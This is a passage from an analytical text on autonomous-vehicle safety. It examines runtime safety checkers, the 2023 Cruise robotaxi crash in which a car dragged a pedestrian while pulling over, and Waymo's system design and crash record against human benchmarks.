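Wang and colleagues also varied how long the checker waited before taking over, using UniAD on ten routes. When it took over at the first sign of danger, it caught every violation, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. When it required 8 dangerous frames out of 10, 60% were necessary, but it missed half of the violations. Requiring 4 out of 5 worked best, catching every violation with two thirds of the takeovers necessary, though ten routes are too few to settle the right value.

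*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a different kind of monitor, for driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. It tests whether the reasoning and the trajectory agree. A mismatch is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both can rest on the same mistake.

A checker also catches only the kinds of failure its rules cover. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget. In 108 runs, a Simplex checker for collision safety detected none of these faults, since a car can enter a restricted area without hitting anything. A checker with rules for the whole trip raised the success rate from 44% to 73%.

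### When the checker shares the planner's perception

SafetyNet's checker used the same perception output as its planner. If perception missed a pedestrian, the planner could choose a trajectory through that person and the checker would approve it. The checker also relied on forecasts. In Tempe, until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software forecast that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane. A checker that compared the planned trajectory with those forecasts would have found no conflict until then.

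SafetyNet's simulation could not reveal this weakness. The test scenes contained the perception system's recorded output, so a pedestrian it had missed during the recording would also be absent from the simulation, and the simulator would count no collision if the car drove through that spot. The other simulated road users could also slow down to avoid the car, so a following vehicle would tend to brake in time when the car stopped needlessly. This hides the risk of rear-end collisions like those that hard braking caused for Zoox.

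Simulation lets engineers run the same scene with and without a checker, so they know what caused any difference in the outcome. They can create faults that would be too dangerous to try on a road. They can also replace the car's perception with perfect information to measure how much perception errors matter.

Wang and colleagues did the last of these. Their checker used a learned system to build a view of the surroundings from camera images, so it also made perception errors. With that system, the checker cut stop-signal violations on the short routes by 51%, and with perfect information from the simulator it eliminated them. Perfect information helped much less with collisions, raising the reduction from 51% to 57%. Perception errors therefore explained all the remaining stop-signal violations, but most of the remaining collisions must have had other causes, such as wrong forecasts, late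 takeovers or poor choices by the rule-based driver.

Converting a perception system's output into a list of objects doesn't remove its errors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles that use large AI models. But they warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar surroundings inevitably affect the descriptions on which formal checks rely. They want the perception system to report when it is uncertain, so that the checker does not treat uncertain information as fact.

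### Perception without learning

A more thorough remedy is to give the checker its own perception, built without learned components. An earlier design called Perception Simplex does this with lidar. Its detector groups laser points that are close together into objects, without trying to recognise them. Engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be guaranteed.

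The formula implies a speed limit. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the detector is guaranteed to find a standing adult 1.7 metres tall from 80 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, from only 10 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres from about 11 metres per second, or 39 kilometres an hour, if the brakes act at once. Above that speed, the car is no longer guaranteed to stop before reaching the person on the road.

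Perception Simplex's only response to an obstacle that the learned system has missed is to stop. It can't tell which lane the obstacle is in, so it also stops for harmless ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these needless stops by letting the checker use lane positions from the learned system. Designers normally forbid this because an error in the learned system could then disable the protection against such errors.

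Bansal and colleagues allow the checker to use a learned output only if that output and the function under protection, here obstacle detection, do not feed into each other. Lane detection qualifies, but an earlier processing stage that feeds obstacle detection does not, because a single fault there could both hide an obstacle from the planner and give the checker wrong input. They prove that using a permitted output preserves the car's original guarantee, which covers only failures of obstacle detection.

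If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, neither version of the checker guarantees safety, and the new one is somewhat worse. Suppose a lane error and a missed obstacle each make the car unsafe half the time, and a lane error misleads the checker half the time. When both functions fail, the chance of unsafe driving is 75% without a checker, 50% with the original checker and 62.5% with the new one. The added risk is reasonable if double failures are rare. But the condition concerns only whether one function's output feeds into the other. Both functions may use the same camera, and the paper excludes this common cause of failure by assuming that the sensors work.

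The researchers tested the design in simulation, with ten runs for each setting, by making the learned system fail to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time with the learned system alone and stopped every time with either the original checker or the new one. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the car never hit it, but it finished 1 of 10 runs with the original checker and 7 of 10 with the new one. In a separate test, the checker alerted the planner to the obstacle and requested a new trajectory before forcing a stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

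These gains are large, but the guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it does not yet cover a pedestrian walking into the road, as happened in Tempe.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a complete second perception path for when the learned one becomes unreliable. It groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A monitor triggers the switch to this path when it detects a scene unlike the training data. The monitor is itself a neural network, so the second path helps only if a learned component detects that it is needed.

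The researchers tried their monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. When a person lay down in the car's path, the monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car made an emergency stop. After they retrained the perception system on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The researchers have not yet tested the switch to the second perception path.

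## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a safety manoeuvre that caused injury

Checkers such as SafetyNet's protect people by stopping the car or steering it away from danger, but these fallbacks can also cause injury. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. The pull-over was a fallback meant to take the car out of traffic after a collision. The woman survived with severe injuries.

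Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms and blacked out much of Exponent's analysis. Stanford CIS (2024) adds that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the two documents and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

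### From the crosswalk to the second stop

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light on a street with a 25 mph speed limit. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

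The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her, with speeds converted to metres per second.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (m/s) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 2.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 6.0 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 7.9 | The Nissan hits her at 9.7 m/s without braking |
| −0.78 | 8.2 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres short of the point of impact |
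| −0.25 | 8.5 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 8.3 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

During the pull-over the car reached 3.4 metres per second and dragged her about 6 metres. It stopped with its left rear wheel on her legs. The Nissan's driver had fled.

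### Could the robotaxi have missed her?

Exponent calculated that the software would have had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid touching her. This was the moment she landed, which left no time to react. The software took about half a second to react, and braking slowed the car by only 0.2 metres per second before the impact. A human driver would have done no better at that stage, since people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

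Koopman criticises how the robotaxi drove in the seconds before the crash. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned prediction model forecast that she would be clear by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software also had her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's own path, not what might happen if they hit each other.

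When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was still about 23 metres from the place where it would run her over. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 16 metres, so it could have waited more than half a second before braking and still stopped in time. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi may have been unable to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A human driver would probably still have hit her, because Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to stop. On the comparison test, the robotaxi did roughly as well as a human driver up to the impact, though a computer with a clear view of her and the Nissan could have done better.

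### Why it moved again

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise describes the part of its software that detected collisions and chose a response based on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the contact occurred, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. If the software had classified this crash as a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. It recorded a side collision instead, so the car looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane.

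The collision software misjudged her position, and the car's response depended on where she was. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the software relied on could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It also had trouble classifying her, but this made no difference to the response, because it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Almost the reverse happened in Tempe, where Uber's sensors tracked Elaine Herzberg's position but the software kept changing its classification of her.

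The robotaxi was already standing in the outermost lane, so it had no reason to move. But a second mistake, a mislabelled lane edge on its map, led the software to reject the place where the car had stopped.

Pulling over was a defensible response to a side collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and someone struck by the side of a car is presumably next to it, not under it. But a car that correctly classifies a side collision can still endanger someone by driving off. In the incident behind the Zoox recall mentioned earlier, on 8 May 2025, a scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider again, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

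Cruise's design also didn't require the car to establish where the person was before it moved, though there was plenty of evidence to check. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had activated as the front wheel ran over her. Two seconds into the pull-over, traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.

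A monitor for mechanical faults ended the dragging. By 5.8 seconds after the impact, the left rear wheel had turned out of step with the others for long enough that the software put the car into a degraded state, a mode for faulty vehicles. The car then took another three seconds to stop, although braking at 6 metres per second squared from its top speed during the manoeuvre would have taken about 0.6 seconds. Without the wheel monitor, the pull-over could have continued for up to 30 metres.

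Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The robotaxi therefore did clearly worse after its first stop than an alert human driver would have done.

### A simple manoeuvre with demanding inputs

To pull over safely after a crash, even at jogging speed, a car needs correct information about what kind of collision it has had, where its lane ends and whether anybody is in front of the wheels. A crash makes this information harder to get, because people end up too close to the car for its sensors and the software loses track of objects. The event that triggers the fallback can thus also corrupt the information the fallback needs, which makes it a common-cause failure. Engineers might reasonably expect to verify a manoeuvre that looks far easier than driving through a city, but they could have checked the rule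 "after a side collision, pull over" for every possible input without finding this problem.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a crash, even to reach a minimal risk condition, until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car.

More test driving would probably not have revealed the flaw. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so at those rates the chance of at least one such crash was between 5% and 39%. Cruise's chief executive described the crash as an "edge case", and staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) counters in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging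 Mishap* that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane. But the engineers could have found the flaw without test driving or foreseeing the Nissan, by asking what the pull-over would do if someone were under the car.

### Stay still, ask or pull over

Moving after a crash is best treated as a separate function from driving, with its own rules about who may authorise it. After any contact that might involve a person, the car can stay where it is, ask a remote human for instructions, or pull over by itself.

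Staying still avoids the risks of further movement, but other vehicles may hit the stopped car. Suppose an approaching driver takes 3 seconds to react in the dark, the top of Exponent's range, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 25 miles an hour, that driver needs about 44 metres to stop. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, the distance is 165 metres, and a car stopped just beyond a bend would be in serious danger. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox described a similar risk, that robotaxis might stop in front of an oncoming lane and another driver might fail to react.

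The place where a car stops may also be dangerous. In June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, an empty Zoox car drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene, braked hard and stopped there. It reversed only under remote guidance. A car that has stopped on top of someone also keeps its weight on them, although in San Francisco the rescuers asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman.

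Remote assistance takes time and needs a working connection. Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona who stepped in only when a car requested help. They connected within about five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes in the Cruise investigation, one operator saw the woman thrown on to the bonnet and heard the bumps, while another saw that the car was "already pulling over to the side". They had no chance to prevent that manoeuvre, because the robotaxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. If it had waited longer, someone might have noticed the woman's legs in the side camera's video. But cameras show little of what is under a car, the video arrived with a delay, and a remote operator can give a wrong answer.

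The staff also have to know when a collision has happened. Zoox detects impacts and alerts its remote team with a system that is independent of the software that tracks people. Cruise's car sent a clip of the impact within seconds, yet Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

Pulling over clears the lane and lowers the risk of a second collision, but it's the only one of the three that can drag somebody. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because of complaints about robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews. The published analysis doesn't confirm this.

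After a collision on a city street, the best default is for the car to stay still and ask a person to confirm that nobody is under or beside it before it moves. If the connection fails, the car should stay where it is. This would delay traffic only a little, because Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. The delays would be somewhat greater than that figure suggests, since a car that treats every unidentified object as a possible person would also wait after hitting a traffic cone. Fast roads and fires need exceptions, which are harder to write.

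Most of this rule passes the specification test. Engineers can specify that after contact with anything other than a vehicle, the brakes stay on until a human releases them, and they can check that the software does this. The car must still detect the contact, but it doesn't have to determine which side was hit or recognise a leg. Cruise's robotaxi did detect the collision, so the rule would have kept it still.

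A safety driver could have done the same job. The Tempe crash showed how attention fades in a car that mostly drives itself, but noticing that the car has just run over something takes much less vigilance than watching for a rare hazard.

### The recall and the permits

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the cars kept driving with the same software for about three more weeks.

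In November Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It told NHTSA that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not explain whether the new software recognises such collisions better or keeps the car stationary more often. Better recognition would leave the fallback dependent on perception. Zoox's 2025 update both improved the tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevented the car from moving when someone is close (Carrier Management, 2025).

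California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the DMV found that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and that the cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that the company could still test with safety drivers. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, as ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reported.

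The DMV's other ground was that Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators, and agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Regulators depend on such reports because the company holds the video and logs, and without that evidence nobody outside the company can tell whether a fallback protected or injured someone.

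## Waymo's driver: a learned system in charge, a separate checker and the crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was already running driverless taxis in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permits there. By September 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). It publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, while its competitors publish only some of this data or none. Waymo's record is therefore the best public evidence on how safely a car drives when a learned component chooses the trajectory.

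### A trained planner with readable by-products

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes one large model in which two parts interpret the surroundings. One part quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. The other is a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, which Waymo built with Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, the car has room to pass, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder uses the output of both parts to forecast what other road users will do and generate the car's own trajectory.

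Waymo's planner is a learned component. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says it is at best a great exaggeration to claim that Waymo still relies on a collection of handwritten rules, as many people believe.

The model's parts exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that people cannot read. The model also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and road elements such as lanes. Software in the car can use this description to check a trajectory. Engineers can also read it after a crash, much as investigators in Tempe read Uber's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg.

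The description doesn't fully explain the trajectory, though, because the planner also receives the embeddings, which may contain information that the list of objects lacks. If the car swerves when the list shows nothing in its way, an engineer can tell that something else caused the swerve but may not be able to identify it.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it. The full model is also the basis for the simulator, where the driving software practises, and for the "critic", a model that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, warns that without a good critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the planner and the critic could inherit the same mistake from the full model, just as Mobileye's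 two channels could inherit one from a shared teacher network.

### An AI-based backstop

A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. In August Waymo described this layer as an "AI-based safety system" that tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes no other automatic part that can overrule the layer, so it appears to be the top decision level for trajectories.

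The company adds that the layer incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This leaves open how much of the decision is learned. Learned perception might supply the positions of objects while a written rule checks the trajectory against them, as in SafetyNet. A network might instead classify the trajectory as acceptable or not. Or Waymo might use reinforcement learning only during development, to search for bad trajectories that the checks miss. Engineers could verify much more of the checker in this last case than if a network made the decision.

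Whether a check can avoid learned components also depends on what it tests. A car rounding a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 15 metres per second and a radius of 20 metres, that is 11.25 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can supply on a dry road. A written rule can reject this trajectory from its shape and speed alone. A check for red lights needs learned perception to identify the light's colour, and a check for collisions also needs a forecast of where everyone will be. Waymo could therefore enforce physical limits deterministically and still depend on learned components for the checks that protect pedestrians.

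It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the trajectory also generates "signals for trajectory validation", so at least some of the checker's input seems to come from the model it is checking. Zoox, by contrast, describes a collision check with its own perception. Waymo does not state in either post whether its layer has separate sensors or training data, what the car does after a rejection, how often rejections happen or how many are mistaken. SafetyNet reports how often its checker took control and how the car performed without it.

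Waymo calls a separate checker "non-negotiable", so it agrees with Mobileye that a learned planner should not have final authority. Unlike Mobileye, it allows the checker itself to use AI. If Waymo's description is accurate, a company can run a large fleet with a checker that is not fully deterministic. The crash record is evidence of how that fleet has performed, but not of whether AI makes the checker better, because Waymo has not published a comparison with a checker that uses only written rules.

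### Fewer crashes than the benchmark

On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its previous release, *From the road* (2026), covered more than 220 million miles through March and reported almost the same percentages, including 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark.

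Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided for each outcome, which is enough to calculate the approximate numbers of expected and observed crashes. For example, 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.8% reduction, so about 58 were expected (55/0.948) and about 3 occurred.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
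| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The counts include crashes in which another driver was at fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo. With only three serious crashes, the true rate is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact. The count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

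The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. The rows below cover crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected | Observed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

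Many of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and other drivers seem to have caused most of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

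### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, so the comparison covers ordinary city streets.

The rates count vehicles in crashes, because counting crashes would make a robotaxi fleet look worse than it is. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet, the fleet has one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes would make the fleet appear twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although each vehicle crashed after 100 miles.

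Waymo then makes two adjustments that raise the benchmark. In one, it divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The other adjustment is for location. Robotaxis often drive in busy city centres because that is where customers want to go. Suppose the human crash rate is 4 per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and people drive 20% of their miles downtown. The citywide human rate is then 1.6. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 3.4. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each by how much its own cars drive there. According to the release notes from Waymo (2025), this raised the benchmark by 18% for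 airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes in data through July 2024.

Both adjustments are reasonable, and Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the benchmark with or without them. The benchmark is now 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Multiplying the benchmark by 0.68 and dividing by 1.29 removes both adjustments, if the 2024 ratio still holds. That leaves a benchmark of about 2, and Waymo's rate would still be about two thirds lower.

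In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 to identify incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 81% below the human rate.

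Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The weaker result in San Francisco may partly reflect gaps in the human data. Waymo points out that California police records miss many crashes that damage only property.

### What zero crashes can show

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injury or death in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. The true rate can't be zero, but we can estimate how high it could be by reversing the calculation behind the evidence test. If crashes occur independently and there are none in N miles, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

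For Los Angeles, the upper limit is 3/67.1, or 0.045 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark there is 0.15, so the evidence supports a rate at least 70% lower. Waymo also reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper limit is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. At the human rate, there would be about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 15%. Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction for both cities, but only the Los Angeles figure is good evidence of a rate below the human benchmark.

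In 2016 the American research institute RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The rule gives the same figure, since Americans then died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, so RAND concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before cars went on sale.

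Waymo's total for June was less than 4 million miles short of RAND's figure, a distance its fleet was then covering in about a week. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that one person died in San Francisco in a collision between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026), citing federal records, reports that a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in Dallas in a crash involving a Waymo and other vehicles. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes.

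The first two crashes fall within the cities and dates of the latest release. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash instead of every death. At that rate, one would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6%.

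The evidence on deaths is therefore encouraging but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. After two events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, which gives an upper limit of 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Counting the Dallas crash as a third event raises the 6.3 to 7.8. The fleet would then need about 350 million miles with no further fatal crash to show that its rate is below the human one, which would take about 20 more weeks at June's pace. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for statistical significance.

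Waymo's cars appear to have caused no deaths so far, which puts the upper limit on the rate of deaths they cause at about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit isn't directly comparable to the human rate of 2.2, which also includes deaths in crashes where the driver did nothing wrong.

### What critics say about the record

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data come from places with mild weather. The benchmark partly accounts for these limits because it compares Waymo with people driving in the same parts of the same cities, who also encountered little snow. The result can't be carried over to Minneapolis in January, but the mild weather doesn't make the comparison in Phoenix unfair.

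The benchmark does not adjust for differences in speed limit or time of day within each half-square-mile cell. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although nearly a quarter of the human records had no speed limit. If Waymo chooses slower streets than other drivers in the same neighbourhood, the injuries in its crashes will be less severe for that reason alone. Time of day has the opposite effect, because crash rates are generally higher late at night and Waymo told Autonomous Vehicle International that it does proportionally about four times as much overnight driving as the average person.

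Some robotaxis also crash with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 81% of those were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for moderate and severe crashes, but the injury figure probably still overstates the safety of the driving a little.

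Automatic emergency braking can't be the main explanation for Waymo's better crash record, although other critics, cited by Infobae, argue that comparing a car full of expensive sensors with an average fleet of older cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that such braking works. By Waymo's account, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's biggest gain was at intersections. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared 25 million Waymo miles with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo.

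The objection is stronger if the standard is a careful driver rather than the average one. Human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one does not make a system "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. British law and the new UN rules both use a competent and careful driver as their standard, so Waymo's figures do not directly show whether its system meets it.

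Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, it lets anyone download the data, and federal rules require it to report its crashes. The IIHS study reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The weakest part of the evidence is the mileage. No federal rule requires companies to report it, so the IIHS researchers also had to use Waymo's figures. Only a very large error in the mileage would reverse the result. If Waymo had driven half as far as it claims, its injury crash rate would still be 64% below the benchmark.

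In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's car may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a safety system, and that it evaluates each new release before using it.

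Pooling works for common crashes but not for rare ones. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles every three months and, at its average rate, should have about 34 injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that rate, the increase to 67 would be obvious. But the fleet should have only about 0.6 serious crashes in the same period, and even if an update doubled that rate, there would be a one in three chance of a quarter with none. The record therefore can't show that the latest software is as safe as earlier versions for the worst outcomes.

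Changes in reporting can also look like changes in driving. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many minor crashes in June 2025, which probably accounts for some of the fall. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which companies had to report both before and after the change.

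Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". Waymo answers that its remote staff only give the car information in unusual situations and that an outside audit found the system to be autonomous by industry standards. The crash record measures the planner, checker, maps, remote staff and operating limits working together. Which of them deserves the credit matters for deciding what to let a learned component do, though it may not matter to passengers.

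### What an average can hide

A low crash rate shows that the whole system does well over all its driving, but not that Waymo has given each function to the right component. Suppose a situation comes up once in 100,000 miles, the car gets it wrong one time in ten, and one in 200 of those mistakes injures somebody. In 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet the situation about 2,700 times, get it wrong about 270 times and injure one or two people. Removing those injuries would change the total from 183 to about 182, and the reduction would still be 82%. But an engineer who knew that the car failed one time in ten would want to change how it made that decision.

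Gains in one function can also hide losses in another. Waymo had 389 fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark predicts. If its cars caused 20 injuries by stopping in dangerous places, and human drivers would have caused only two that way, the overall result would barely change. Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, similarly argues in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

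Understanding AI considered stopping in the wrong place the most serious mistake in its review. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways on to US 101 in San Francisco. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

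By Waymo's rules, such a crash doesn't count towards the 183 unless another vehicle touches the Waymo. The rule makes sense because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, and the two counts have to use the same rule. But a fallback that stops cars in live traffic can cause this kind of crash. The comparison also excludes freeways, although Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in November 2025.

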